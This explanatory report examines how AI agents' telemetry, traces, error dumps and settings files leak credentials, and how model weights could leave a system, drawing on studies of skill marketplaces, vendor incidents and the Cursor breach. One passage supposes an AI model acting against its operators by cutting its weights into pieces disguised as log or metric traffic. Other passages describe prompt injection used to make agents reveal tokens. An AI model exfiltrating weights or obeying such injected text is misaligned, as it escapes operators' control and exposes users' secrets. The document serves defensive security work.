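# Telemetry and debugging data as a leakage path for model weights and agent credentials

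## What do telemetry and debugging data record about an AI system?

Telemetry is data that a running system sends out about its own activity. Companies collect it to find faults, track costs and work out afterwards what a program did. An observability pipeline is the software that captures, forwards and stores this data and makes it searchable. Web services have long had such pipelines, and AI systems now have them too. The main difference is that AI systems' records contain more plain text. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. It reads and writes text at every step, and some of that text is private or contains the passwords and keys the agent uses to reach other systems.

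### Logs, metrics, traces and dumps

A metric is a number that a system reports at regular intervals, and it seldom contains much sensitive information. Elastic's *What is LLM observability?*, a guide from a maker of monitoring software, lists latency, throughput, error rates and token usage as the important metrics for language models. (Tokens here are the word fragments that models read and write, not access tokens.) Operations staff watch metrics on dashboards and set alarms on them.

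A log is a running text record of individual events, such as a login, a warning or a failed request. Engineers search the logs after an alarm to find the error that caused it, and security staff search them to see who did what.

A trace records one request from start to finish, and each step in it, such as a model call or a tool call, is a span. An agent trace records the prompts, model outputs, tool calls and tool results of an agent's session. Developers read it to find the step where a long chain of actions went wrong. These chains grow quickly. OpenAI's *Tracing*, the company's guide to its hosted agents' traces, describes a session with a single 97-second turn, in which one agent and two helper agents produced 11 model-response spans and 10 tool spans and used 252,468 tokens.

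A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory, saved when the program fails so that developers can see its exact state at that moment. Unlike a log line or a span, whose contents a programmer chooses, a crash dump contains whatever was in memory. A support file is a bundle of logs, settings and sometimes recorded traffic that a customer sends to a vendor with a request for help, so people at another company read it.

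### One tool call on its way through the pipeline

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent where order 48213 is. The agent has a general tool for making web requests, which it uses to write a request to the shop's order database. It puts a bearer token in the header, the part of the request that carries information about the sender. A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever holds it. The database checks the token and returns the customer's name, address and delivery date.

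Code inside the agent program, wrapped around the tool call, records the time, the tool's name and, if the operator has asked for them, the arguments. It adds the result when the call returns. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns customers of its Microsoft Office add-ins that the software records a tool's input when the tool starts. The text of an email that Claude drafts therefore reaches the customer's records even if the user never sends it.

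An export library in the same program then batches finished spans and sends them over the network. According to Anthropic, its toolkit for building agents, the Agent SDK, exports traces and logs every 5 seconds and metrics every 60. Exporting may also require a credential, which is a secret in addition to any in the exported data. For example, the sample configuration in *Monitoring*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent Claude Code, includes a bearer token in the header of every export request.

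The batches go to a collector, a separate program that receives telemetry from many sources, can filter it, and passes it on. Whoever sets the collector's address decides who gets the data. Claude Code ignores export settings that come with a downloaded code repository, so a repository cannot redirect a developer's traces. An administrator can lock the destination for a whole company, but Anthropic says that before version 2.1.251, a developer's own setting for detailed tracing could still send logs and traces elsewhere.

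The collector sends the span to a store, which is a database with a search page. Reading the customer's address from the order database required a program with a valid token, but anyone allowed to search traces can read it in the store. Finally, people copy traces out of the store, as when an engineer attaches one to a support request to the database vendor, or a training team downloads a month of sessions as examples for a new model. OpenAI's service has a download function for this purpose. Once an organization has enabled export, anyone with an API key that has permission to read traces can download session after session in a format that other tracing tools accept.

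The span for the shop's tool call would look roughly like this. The field names come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open telemetry standard that many vendors follow.

| Field | Value in the example | In the record by default? | Sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier, start and end time | 9c41…, 14:02:07.1 to 14:02:07.4 | Yes | No |
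| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | Yes | No |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `web_request` | Yes | Slightly: names can reveal internal systems |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_77` | Yes | No |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Address of the order database, order number, `Authorization: Bearer k3v9…` | No | Yes: holds a working credential |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Customer's name, address, delivery date | No | Yes: personal data |

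An engineer could see from the first four rows that the call took 0.3 seconds, but not why the agent looked up the wrong order.

AI systems record so much free text because engineers often need it to find faults. In ordinary software, a programmer wrote the steps in advance, and an error code with a line number often leads straight to the fault. A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt, and it writes its steps as text while it runs. Wang (2026) writes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on an AI infrastructure vendor's blog, that debugging often requires the model's settings and, where policy permits, the relevant input and output. If an agent refunded the wrong customer, engineers need to look for the explanation in the prompt, the arguments the model wrote, or a tool result it misread, and these are also the sensitive fields.

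### What the standard leaves out, and what products put in

OpenTelemetry's conventions leave content fields off by default. They assign the requirement level "opt-in" to the model's input and output messages, system instructions, tool definitions, the arguments and results of tool calls, and retrieval queries and documents. The specification warns that inputs and outputs are likely to contain personal data. It also gives practical reasons for the default: content takes up a lot of storage, regulations may restrict it, and a company may want operational data and user data to be accessible to different people.

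Developers can handle content in three ways. They can record none, which is the default. They can write it straight into the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable mainly for test environments or for stores that satisfy privacy rules. Or they can keep it in separate storage with its own access controls and put only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems that handle sensitive data. With separate storage, the upload function should run regardless of the opt-in switches, even for requests whose traces the system discards to save space. An operator can therefore have a complete archive of prompts in separate storage even when the spans contain no content.

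These conventions are still provisional. OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang found on August 21 that they still had "Development" status and no official release. They are also voluntary. They define names and recommended defaults, and each product's maker decides whether and how to use them.

Several makers follow the recommendation. Anthropic's Agent SDK sends no telemetry until a developer enables it, and then sends durations, model names, tool names and token counts, but not the content that the agent reads and writes. Claude Code has separate switches for prompts, tool arguments (including shell commands) and tool output. In the shop example, turning on the switch for arguments would record the bearer token in the trace, and turning on the switch for output would record the customer's address. The option for the model's replies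 follows the one for prompts unless the operator sets it separately, so a single change can add both sides of a conversation to the logs. Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs in isolated containers, has one switch for both prompts and responses in its own agent product, and it is off by default.

OpenAI made the opposite choice for its hosted agents: tracing is on for new sessions, and the spans show recorded inputs, outputs, tool arguments and results. OpenAI already receives most of this text because it runs the model, but the trace adds a searchable second copy that people with access to the project can open.

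Anthropic's Office add-ins show that the data telemetry includes by default can depend on where it is sent. A filter removes sensitive fields from telemetry sent to Anthropic. In the usual setups, that filter does not run when a company sends the telemetry to its own collector instead, so the collector receives prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and document addresses. With the Outlook add-in, the tool outputs can include emails and calendar entries of people who never used Claude. This is reasonable, since companies set up such collectors to get an audit trail and the data is theirs, but they then have to guard the more sensitive copy. Anthropic tells customers to treat the collector as holding mailbox content.

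Such exports are becoming easier to set up. In October 2026, Anthropic added trace export to its developer platform as a public beta, which lets customers send traces of Claude agents to the monitoring tools they already use (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*).

### What one product sends

Documentation describes what a product should send. There is also an outside inspection of Warp, a terminal with built-in AI features. A terminal is the window where developers type commands, passwords and keys.

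Warp's *Privacy* page describes the company's telemetry as high-level usage data and includes a long table of events, which Warp says contain nothing a user wrote. The same page says Warp may also collect "AI interactions and console inputs" from users who have not opted out. Warp says it always removes secrets from AI interactions. It also promises that its servers keep no console interactions when telemetry is disabled, which suggests that they may keep some when it is enabled.

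The inspection, Speedscale's *What the Warp Terminal Sends Home*, dates from April 2026 and covers one version of Warp on one Mac. Speedscale sells tools for capturing network traffic, so it had an interest in showing that such inspection is useful. Its own tool recorded 39 requests but missed Warp's core traffic, which bypasses the usual proxy setting. A capture of raw network packets showed the missing connections, but only in encrypted form. On the third attempt, Speedscale redirected Warp's server name to its own machine, installed a certificate that the Mac trusted, and could then read the contents.

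Warp sent its servers every command, along with its output, the working directory, the user name and the computer's name, all tied to the user's account. A request to the AI features was about 10 kilobytes and contained the prompt, the command history, the project's instruction file for AI agents, and descriptions of more than 24 "skills" (saved instructions for an agent), several of them for internal company tools. Error reports were as large as 170 kilobytes and included the last 100 actions in the interface and the app's full configuration.

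The captured payload is good evidence that command output left the machine, but weaker evidence that credentials did. The command Speedscale showed was `whoami`, which returns a user name. Speedscale argued that a command containing a cloud key would be sent the same way, and that no filter catches every form a secret can take, but it did not report a test in which a key got through. Warp mentions AI interactions in its promise to remove secrets, but does not say whether it also removes them from the command log. Speedscale confirmed that opting out stopped this telemetry, although the AI features kept sending their context because a model on a server needs it to answer.

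### Credentials, weights and three routes between them

A credential is data that grants access, such as a password, an API key, a signing key or a session token. Agents need many of them because each system they work with requires one. A leaked credential can be used until its owner revokes it, which stops it from working. In the shop example, the bearer token may by now be in the collector, the store, a support request and a training set. Revoking it makes all four copies useless, but the customer's address stays readable in each.

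Model weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. Anyone who has them and knows the model's architecture can run the model on their own machines, outside the developer's control. For a company that trains leading models, the weights are among the most valuable files it owns. They often take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, compared with a few kilobytes for a typical span. Because of this difference in size, telemetry endangers weights in different ways than it endangers a token, through three distinct routes.

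A memory dump from a program that runs a model can include the model's weights, because the program holds them in memory. A trace span has no field for weights.

An attacker can also reach weights through a credential in the record. The credential may be a line of text, such as a key to the storage system that holds the weights or a token for an account with access to that system. How far the attacker gets depends on what the credential permits.

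Finally, weights can leave over the telemetry channel. Monitoring data has to leave the machines it describes to be useful, so even a closely guarded computing cluster usually lets some of it out. An intruder who already has access to the weights, or an AI model acting against its operators, could deliberately cut them into pieces and send them out disguised as logs or metrics. The main obstacle is the size of the weights, which have to fit within the egress (data leaving the protected network) that the operator allows.

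## How do credentials get into an agent's logs and traces?

In the shop example, the bearer token reached the trace because the operator had turned on recording for tool arguments. Turning it off prevents tokens from leaking that way. In most of the documented leaks, however, nobody had chosen to record a credential, and the people running the system often did not know that their records contained any. The cases below happened during different parts of an agent's work, such as running a script, passing a request through a gateway or saving a permission.

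### Printed debugging output

A skill is an add-on for an agent, made up of written instructions and usually a few scripts. People share skills through public marketplaces and code repositories. The agent framework (the program that connects the model to its tools) adds the instructions to the model's context, the text the model receives as input. The model then runs the scripts. Many frameworks run them directly on the user's machine, so a script can read whatever the user can. That includes configuration files and environment variables (named values the operating system passes to a program when it starts), where developers often keep API keys.

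Programmers add print statements to check values while writing a script. On their own machines, the printed text appears in a terminal and usually goes no further. When an agent runs the script, the model cannot observe the run directly, so the framework captures the printed text and adds it to the model's context as the tool's result. The framework cannot easily distinguish the output the model needs from debugging output the programmer forgot to remove.

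*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Workspace skill that printed the user's access token and refresh token, which can be used to obtain new access tokens when old ones expire. Anyone who can talk to the agent afterwards can ask it for the tokens. An attacker can also obtain them by hiding instructions for the model in a web page, a form of prompt injection that the researchers confirmed worked in a sandbox. The tokens also spread into the agent's records. A trace that includes tool results holds one copy. Frameworks generally resend the conversation with each model call, so a trace that includes model inputs can hold another copy in the span for each later call.

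To measure how common such leaks are, Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of the skill marketplace SkillsMP on February 12, 2026, when it listed 170,226 skills. They randomly sampled 17,022 of them, because they planned to run suspicious skills one at a time and could not do that for the whole marketplace.

The researchers first searched the skills' instructions and code for signs of credentials, such as the opening characters of well-known API keys. This matched 8,679 skills, many of them harmless, such as those that only told users they would need an API key. They therefore kept instruction text only if a credential term appeared near a verb such as "send" or "log", or if the wording resembled prompt injection or an attempt to trick someone into revealing a secret. They kept code only if it passed the credential to a function that transmits, logs or saves data. That left 3,156 skills.

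Each of these skills ran in an isolated container, with Claude Code as the agent. The researchers planted fake credentials in environment variables, configuration files and arguments, with a marker unique to each skill, and monitored the network traffic, files and printed output. Every skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions hidden in the content it processed. The study kept the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one hostile run.

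Three of the researchers then compared each skill's advertised purpose with its behavior. They judged 907 skills benign, because sending the credential was a declared and necessary part of the job. They judged 437 careless and 83 malicious. The 520 careless or malicious skills make up 3.1% of the sample and contained 1,708 separate issues, which fall into ten patterns.

| Origin | Pattern | Typical form | Issues |
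|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Information exposure | Tokens in printed output and debug messages | 1,007 |
| Careless | Hardcoded credentials | Keys in source code or documentation | 249 |
| Careless | Insecure storage | Passwords in command-line arguments or web addresses | 110 |
| Careless | Artifact leakage | Keys in temporary files or command history | 5 |
| Malicious | Remote exploitation | Backdoors through which an attacker runs commands | 176 |
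| Malicious | Defense evasion | Commands encoded to get past scanners | 116 |
| Malicious | Credential compromise | Theft of SSH keys or environment variables | 28 |
| Malicious | Data exfiltration | Keyloggers, data sent to an attacker's address | 12 |
| Malicious | Resource hijacking | Cryptocurrency miners | 4 |
| Malicious | Persistence | Lasting hidden access to the machine | 1 |

Debug printing accounts for 1,007 of the 1,708 issues (59%) and 73.5% of the 1,371 careless ones, and it affects 352 skills. Even the rarest careless pattern can be serious. For example, one skill for packaging Mac software wrote a private signing key in plain text to a temporary folder that other programs can read on most Unix systems.

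In 397 of the 520 skills, the leak depended on the instructions and the code together. For example, the instructions may direct the agent to pass the user's password to a function, which then forwards it to an address that isn't in the instructions. A scanner that reads only code can miss these leaks. Another 16 skills leaked through their instructions alone.

Chen and colleagues describe 89.6% of the leaked credentials as immediately exploitable, but the figure counts skills rather than credentials. Of the 520 skills, 466 exposed a credential through at least one channel while running, without special privileges. In the other 54, the credential was in the source code and did not appear at run time. The planted credentials were fake, so the test shows that a secret reaches an output, not that anyone has used a stolen one. Of the 437 careless skills, 237 leaked the credential in at most one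 of the three ordinary runs but leaked it when the content was hostile. A token that a script prints into its own user's session has also not yet reached a stranger. The harm depends on who can read the session's records and on what untrusted text the agent reads next.

The 3.1% figure may be too low because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript in detail, it did not follow a secret from one variable to another, and each container ran for at most 120 seconds. All the skills also came from one marketplace.

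Hardcoded credentials appeared in 107 skills. In about 72% of these cases, the commit messages referred to AI assistants such as Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that coding assistants spread the practice of hardcoding credentials, but they give no matching figure for skills without hardcoded credentials. If most skill authors use an assistant, the share would be high even if assistants had no effect on the practice.

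After the researchers reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks. A fork is someone else's independent copy of a code repository, so deleting a key from the original does not delete it from the forks. The key also stays in the original's history, because Git, the version-control software these repositories use, keeps every earlier version of a file. *Secret leakage risks*, a guide from GitHub, the largest host of such repositories, warns that secrets also spread to backups and build logs. Malicious code persists in the same way. One attack payload appeared in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names.

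Revoking the key would also disable the copies in forks, but owners often do not revoke it. According to SC Media, the security company GitGuardian found that 64% of the secrets exposed in 2022 were still active in 2025.

### Logging a whole request

LiteLLM makes a gateway, a program that forwards requests from a company's applications to the providers of AI models and tracks spending. Customers can add guardrails, which check requests or replies, for example to stop personal data from leaving the company. The gateway logs each guardrail's result so that operators can find out later why a guardrail blocked something.

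LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), dated March 18, explains how API keys got into that log. While the gateway handles a request, it keeps all the request's data in one structure. This includes the original headers, stored in a part named `secret_fields` that LiteLLM intended only for use during the call. A guardrail written by a customer could return the entire structure instead of a short verdict. The logging code saved what the guardrail returned without removing `secret_fields`, so the Authorization header went into the log with its credential in plain text.

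From there, administrators could see it in the spend logs in LiteLLM's own interface, and anyone with access to the company's telemetry store could see it in OpenTelemetry traces. Other monitoring tools that received guardrail data could get it as well. People who only needed to read dashboards could therefore act as the application whose key they saw, although the bug did not let outsiders past the gateway's login.

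This exposure could occur only if a customer had written a guardrail that returned the full structure. LiteLLM lists the duration as unknown and does not estimate how many customers were affected. It fixed the logging code in version 1.82.3 and told customers with such guardrails to check their stored logs and traces and rotate any credentials that may have appeared there.

Programmers often log whole objects so they don't have to predict which field will matter when something breaks. But no single person may know everything an object contains. Here, the customer who wrote the guardrail may not have known that the request data included headers, and LiteLLM's logging code did not account for a guardrail that returned all of that data. An operator following OpenTelemetry's advice on content could also have missed the leak, because LiteLLM wrote the header into `guardrail_response`, which is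 not one of the standard's opt-in fields.

### Redaction that misses a second copy

Developers use LangSmith to record and inspect runs of applications built on language models. Its client libraries run inside the application and send the records to LangSmith. They have a setting that hides the model's outputs, called `hideOutputs` in JavaScript and `hide_outputs` in Python. A developer might turn it on because the application handles medical questions or because its replies can include text from internal files.

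The setting did not fully hide streamed replies, which an application shows piece by piece as the model produces them. LangSmith's libraries recorded each piece as a separate `new_token` event, in addition to the finished output. The redaction code processed the record's `inputs` and `outputs` fields but not its list of events, so LangSmith still received the complete text in fragments that a reader could reassemble. A developer who checked the output field would have found it hidden, as expected.

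This flaw is listed publicly as CVE-2026-41182. IBM's *Security Bulletin* includes it among the problems IBM fixed in its Engineering AI Hub. A credential could leak this way only if the model wrote it, for instance by quoting a configuration file or drafting a command with a password in it. The severity score is 5.3 out of 10, which is moderate, and the published description mentions no actual theft. Version 0.5.19 of the JavaScript library and version 0.7.31 of the Python library fix the flaw for new records but don't remove text from old ones, so a team that relied on the setting still has to check its stored runs for streamed text.

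### Error reports that keep the full request

Saving the whole of a failed request helps with debugging, since the fault could be in any part of it. When an API call failed, Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research, wrote the full HTTP request, including the Authorization header in plain text, to a file on the user's machine.

The request dumps became more dangerous when users shared their setup. Hermes can export a user's profile, and the exporter excluded the files that most obviously hold secrets, such as login data, logs and session transcripts, but not the request dumps. A notice on the project's public issue tracker warned users about this in October 2026. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes on its own website, then checked the machine it runs on and found seven dumps, each with a live token. This check covered only one installation and does not show how many people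 had shared a profile containing a token.

Foma also tested a second leakage path, the script `hermes_forensic_extract.py`, which investigators can use to collect evidence from a Hermes installation after a security incident. Foma ran it on a test folder that contained one fake token in a realistic dump. The token appeared unchanged in the evidence file, so sending that file to a colleague would also expose the token. Hermes has since added a filter to its exports, but the script bypasses it by reading the dumps directly from disk.

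By November 12, the development version of Hermes masked the header and redacted the rest of the request before writing a dump. This protects every later use of the file, not just exports as an export filter would, but it does not redact dumps already on disk. According to Foma, Claude Code filters later, removing known types of keys before it uploads a transcript with a user's feedback but leaving the session log on the user's disk in plain text. In the intrusion at Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, the attacker used credentials that had stayed unredacted in stored agent traces.

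### Approvals that store the command

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a new shell command. The user can approve it once or choose "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, the first time a user chooses the second option in a project, Claude Code creates a file called `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project's folder. The security company Lakera explains in *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* that the file identifies the approved command by storing its exact text. If the agent wrote a database password into the command, the file now contains that password.

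This is technically a settings file rather than telemetry, but it also serves as a partial log of what the agent has run, and it grows with every approval. Apiiro, another security company, searched public GitHub repositories for copies of the file. *Claude Code guarda comandos con credenciales en el proyecto* (Blanco, 2026) dates the results to November 5, 2026.

News reports of the results give totals that seem to conflict. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and 1,160 elsewhere, for a total of 2,282. The figures in IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) resolve the difference. InfoQ's 1,122 is the number of settings files,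 which together hold 1,379 distinct secrets. Adding the 1,160 found elsewhere gives 2,539. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, breaks the rest down further.

| What Apiiro counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Public copies of `settings.local.json` | 104,185 |
| Copies with at least one secret | 1,122 |
| Distinct secrets in those copies | 1,379 |
| Further secrets in Git history, shared settings files and agent transcripts | 1,160 |
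| Of these, secrets that remained only in Git history | 734, in 509 repositories |
| Shared `settings.json` files with a secret | 298 |
| All secrets | 2,539, in 1,994 repositories |

About 1% of the public copies contained a secret, but the risk rises steeply with use. One in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes had one, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Blanco counts 501 of the 1,379 secrets in the current files as opening a database directly: 379 database passwords and 122 administrative keys for Supabase, a hosted database service. Apiiro did not try any of them, so the number that still worked is unknown. A working password is also of little use to a stranger if the database accepts connections only from the developer's machine.

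Lakera had found the same file earlier in npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428. Of those files, 33, or about one in 13, contained live credentials. That rate is roughly seven times Apiiro's, though it comes from far fewer files and from packages that people had published for others to install.

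Claude Code tries to keep the file private by adding it, when it creates the file, to that computer's list of files for Git to ignore. Cornelißen describes three situations in which this fails. The folder may become a Git repository only later. Someone may copy the project to another computer, which does not have the list. Or the file may already be in the repository, in which case Git keeps tracking it, including each new approval. The agent itself contributed to some of the leaks. In 539 of the affected repositories, Claude co-wrote a commit that changed the file. Claude Code's commit instructions warn against including `.env` and `credentials.json`, which often contain secrets, but do not mention its own settings file.

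Two widely used secret scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed the secrets in 215 of the 1,122 files. They mainly look for keys with a recognizable prefix followed by random characters, so they can miss a password that a person chose if it looks like an ordinary word, even when it follows `PGPASSWORD=` in a command.

Apiiro reproduced the behavior with recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which suggests that a better model would not solve the problem. Of the 16 coding agents it examined, only Claude Code saved the full command to a project file by default, so other designs are possible. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News on November 7 that the software had not filtered secrets itself and that the team was considering a simple scan for them, but he gave no date. According to Apiiro, users had been reporting the behavior since August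 2025 without an answer from Anthropic.

Until that changes, users can approve a pattern, such as every command that starts with `npm run`, so that the file stores no specific arguments. However, the agent may then run any command that fits the pattern without asking. Users can also keep the password in an environment variable and have the agent write only the variable's name, such as `$DB_URL`. The shell fills in the value when it runs the command.

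### When the model never sees the credential

An agent that uses a credential tends to leave it in whatever records its work, such as a trace, an error file or a list of permissions. Foma concludes from the Hermes and Cursor cases that an agent working on someone's infrastructure has to see the credentials, so everything that records what the agent saw will contain them. The evidence fits the claim about records well, but the claim that the agent has to see the credentials is too strong, because an agent can use a credential that its model never reads.

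The variable name is the simplest example. If the model writes `$DB_URL`, its output, the saved approval and the tool arguments in the trace all contain only a harmless name. This would have prevented many of the leaks that Apiiro found, and a streamed reply cannot contain a password that the model does not know. It would not have helped with the Google Workspace skill, because the script had the real tokens and printed them. A stronger separation would keep the credential out of the script as well. A credential broker does this by adding the key to a request after the request has left the agent. Chen and colleagues recommend that frameworks give the model and the skills separate memory and network access, and that they remove recognizable credentials from printed output before the model reads it.

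Keeping credentials out of an agent's reach requires restricting every tool it can use. Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic's GitHub automation for Claude Code hid credentials from shell commands but left an API key readable through the agent's file-reading tool, a gap that Anthropic has since closed.

Even complete separation does not prevent leaks like those at Hermes and LiteLLM. Hermes saved the header of a request that its own program had sent, and would have done so even if the model had never seen the token. At LiteLLM, the keys appeared in the logs of the gateway, which is the kind of component these designs move the credential to. A broker also has to hold the key in order to use it, and its operators need logs to find faults. The benefit is that they only have to keep keys out of one program's records, instead of those of every script and session.

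## What can an attacker do with stolen agent traces?

A credential in a trace causes harm only when an unauthorized person reads the trace and tries the credential. In October 2026, an intruder copied a collection of old agent traces from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, found working credentials in them, and used those to get into tools that Cursor's staff relied on. The attacker also placed malware in Cursor's extension marketplace before the company stopped the intrusion. Other companies have lost traces, logs or chat transcripts too, but their public accounts cover only the earlier steps of such an attack.

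### From a vendor's key to a tampered extension

Cursor may use some customers' coding sessions to train models. It kept traces of such sessions in a cloud storage bucket that it shared with Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for others. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, dated November 13, 2026, most of the traces were from 2025. All came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps a customer's data out of training.

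Cursor had issued Fireworks an access key for the bucket. Fireworks, which intruders had also broken into, exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy the data. The bucket was read-only, so the attacker could not change or delete anything in it, but could still search the copied data for secrets.

A small number of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had not redacted. The attacker used them to access some of the third-party SaaS tools that Cursor uses. These tools contained archived source code not in production use, customer support data, emails, usage metrics and contact details. They also contained summaries of some coding agent conversations and credentials that users had sent to the support team.

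Cursor does not explain why traces kept for training contained credentials for its own tools. A likely reason is that its staff write code with Cursor, so some of their sessions were in the bucket as well.

The attacker next targeted the extension marketplace, where developers get extensions for Cursor's editor. Cursor copies these from a public registry called Open VSX into a cache and serves them from there. On October 29, the attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension directly into the cache, so the malware never appeared in Open VSX. Cursor attributes this step to "a stolen credential from the exposed data from our internal system", but does not specify which system or what kind of credential. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) points out that the altered copies had the genuine extension's identifier. Developers therefore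 had little reason to be suspicious. The altered copies were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received them.

According to Cursor's *Security notice* of October 29, the extension sent the attacker the names of the computer and its user, the working directories, the email address set in Git, the public IP address and the names of environment variables. It did not send the variables' values, but an attacker can use a name such as `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` to identify machines worth returning to.

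To let the attacker return, the extension also added the attacker's key to the list of keys the computer accepts for SSH, a standard way to log in remotely. It then tried to turn on the SSH service and connect to the attacker's server, using background scripts that retried about once a minute. The attacker had labeled the key `svc-telemetry`, which a user could easily mistake for part of a monitoring service.

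The remote login would have failed on most machines, because switching on SSH requires administrator rights, which the extension normally lacked, and because the malicious code contained errors. The attacker's hosting provider, working with Cursor, later took the server offline. Uninstalling the extension may not remove the key and the scripts, so Cursor published programs that do. Cursor has not said whether the attacker logged in to any user's machine.

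### Why so few credentials were enough

Cursor says that fewer than 0.05% of users had traces exposed and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed, but it gives no absolute numbers. For a product with a million users, each counted as one customer, that would be fewer than 500 people with exposed traces and fewer than 100 with exposed credentials.

Such percentages are useful to a customer who wants to know how likely it is that their own data leaked. An attacker needs only one credential that opens something valuable. Suppose the stolen traces contain *n* working credentials, and each has an independent chance *p* of opening one of the company's internal tools. The chance that at least one of them does is

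1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, the attacker has a 33% chance of getting in with 20 credentials and an 87% chance with 100. These inputs are invented. The formula does not include the number of customers, so if a company had ten times as many customers and leaked the same credentials, the attacker's chances would be the same, even though the company's published percentage would be a tenth as large.

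Trying many credentials also takes little work. An attacker can search stolen traces with the same secret scanners that companies run on their own code, and then test every match automatically.

An attacker could use credentials from the traces that did not open the marketplace itself, as long as they opened a tool containing more credentials, such as a support system to which users had sent their keys. People keep support emails and archived code, like old traces, in case they need them, and nobody tracks which secrets they contain.

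The age of the data offered little protection. Most of the traces were from 2025, so they were at least ten months old by late October 2026. Cursor does not date the individual credentials, and some traces came from other years. But if the useful credentials came from the 2025 traces, they had gone unrevoked for most of a year or longer.

### What the attacker did not reach

Cursor lists many systems and data as unaffected, including customers' code repositories, the requests customers were sending to models at the time, and every other extension in its marketplace. The attacker also did not reach the Cursor app or its official updates, which Cursor ships from a separate code hosting system that the attacker never entered. No release signing key leaked either. Software companies use these keys to mark updates as genuine, so with a key and access to the update system, the attacker could have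 sent malware to everyone who installs Cursor's updates. The malware instead reached only people who requested one extension on one day.

Cursor also says the production systems that run its product were unaffected, which is true only in a narrow sense, because the extension cache was delivering software to live users. Privacy Mode kept customers' prompts and code out of the bucket, but nothing in Cursor's account suggests that it protected people who downloaded the tampered extension or emailed a key to support.

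These assurances come from Cursor, which has an interest in calming its customers, although it did hire outside forensics experts. Its response suggests that the extent of the intrusion was hard to establish. Cursor replaced all credentials in use in its internal systems, even where it had no evidence of exposure. It redeployed its whole production infrastructure and temporarily disabled services "well beyond what the evidence required". The last attacker activity it saw was an attempt on November 1, which it blocked. Cursor does not say when the attacker copied the bucket, so it is unclear how long the intrusion lasted.

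Cursor now restricts where its credentials work when its service providers allow it. An attacker who found one of these restricted credentials in an old trace could not use it from their own computer, even if nobody had revoked it.

### Do thieves try the credentials they find?

Cursor's attacker may have been unusually thorough, but an experiment by the security company Dragos gives broader evidence about what happens to credentials in text that people send to AI models. From July to November 2026, the researcher HD Moore and a team at Dragos sent about two million prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists the bait as AWS keys for an empty account, SSH passwords, unique web addresses and references to private code repositories. The team put each secret in only one prompt to one provider and controlled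 the systems where anyone would try to use it, so each attempt showed which provider the secret had leaked from.

The team found intruders at three or more inference providers, companies that run models for others. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, none of the three knew about the break-in until Dragos contacted them, and the earliest break-in dated back to mid-July. Resellers also read prompts and passed them to companies that should not have had them. They did this even with prompts marked for zero data retention, under which the provider does not routinely store prompts and replies after processing them.

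OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to many inference providers, responded by removing three of them and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the entry points for particular models. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, OpenRouter had not named the three providers by December 1, though it had notified customers who might be affected.

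The number of breached providers is a minimum, because the method detects only people who try the bait. It misses a thief who copies prompts for the business secrets in them or who recognizes a fake key. A login with an AWS key is also stronger evidence than a visit to a web address, because the login suggests that someone was looking for access, whereas an automatic scanner might open an address it finds in a prompt.

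An outsider who downloaded customers' prompts from Together AI, another inference provider, was also interested in credentials. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) confirms that a subset of customers' prompts from June and July leaked. Faisal (2026) explains in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company had collected samples of requests to three models for software testing and stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. One of its AI coding agents then committed a credential for that repository to public code on GitHub, and the outsider used it to download the samples. The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the outsider then tested secrets found in the samples.

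Together AI's samples and Cursor's bucket both held customers' text that the company had copied out of its live service for a legitimate purpose. In both cases, a single leaked credential gave the thief access to the copy, and the thief searched it for more credentials.

### Transcripts and logs at other companies

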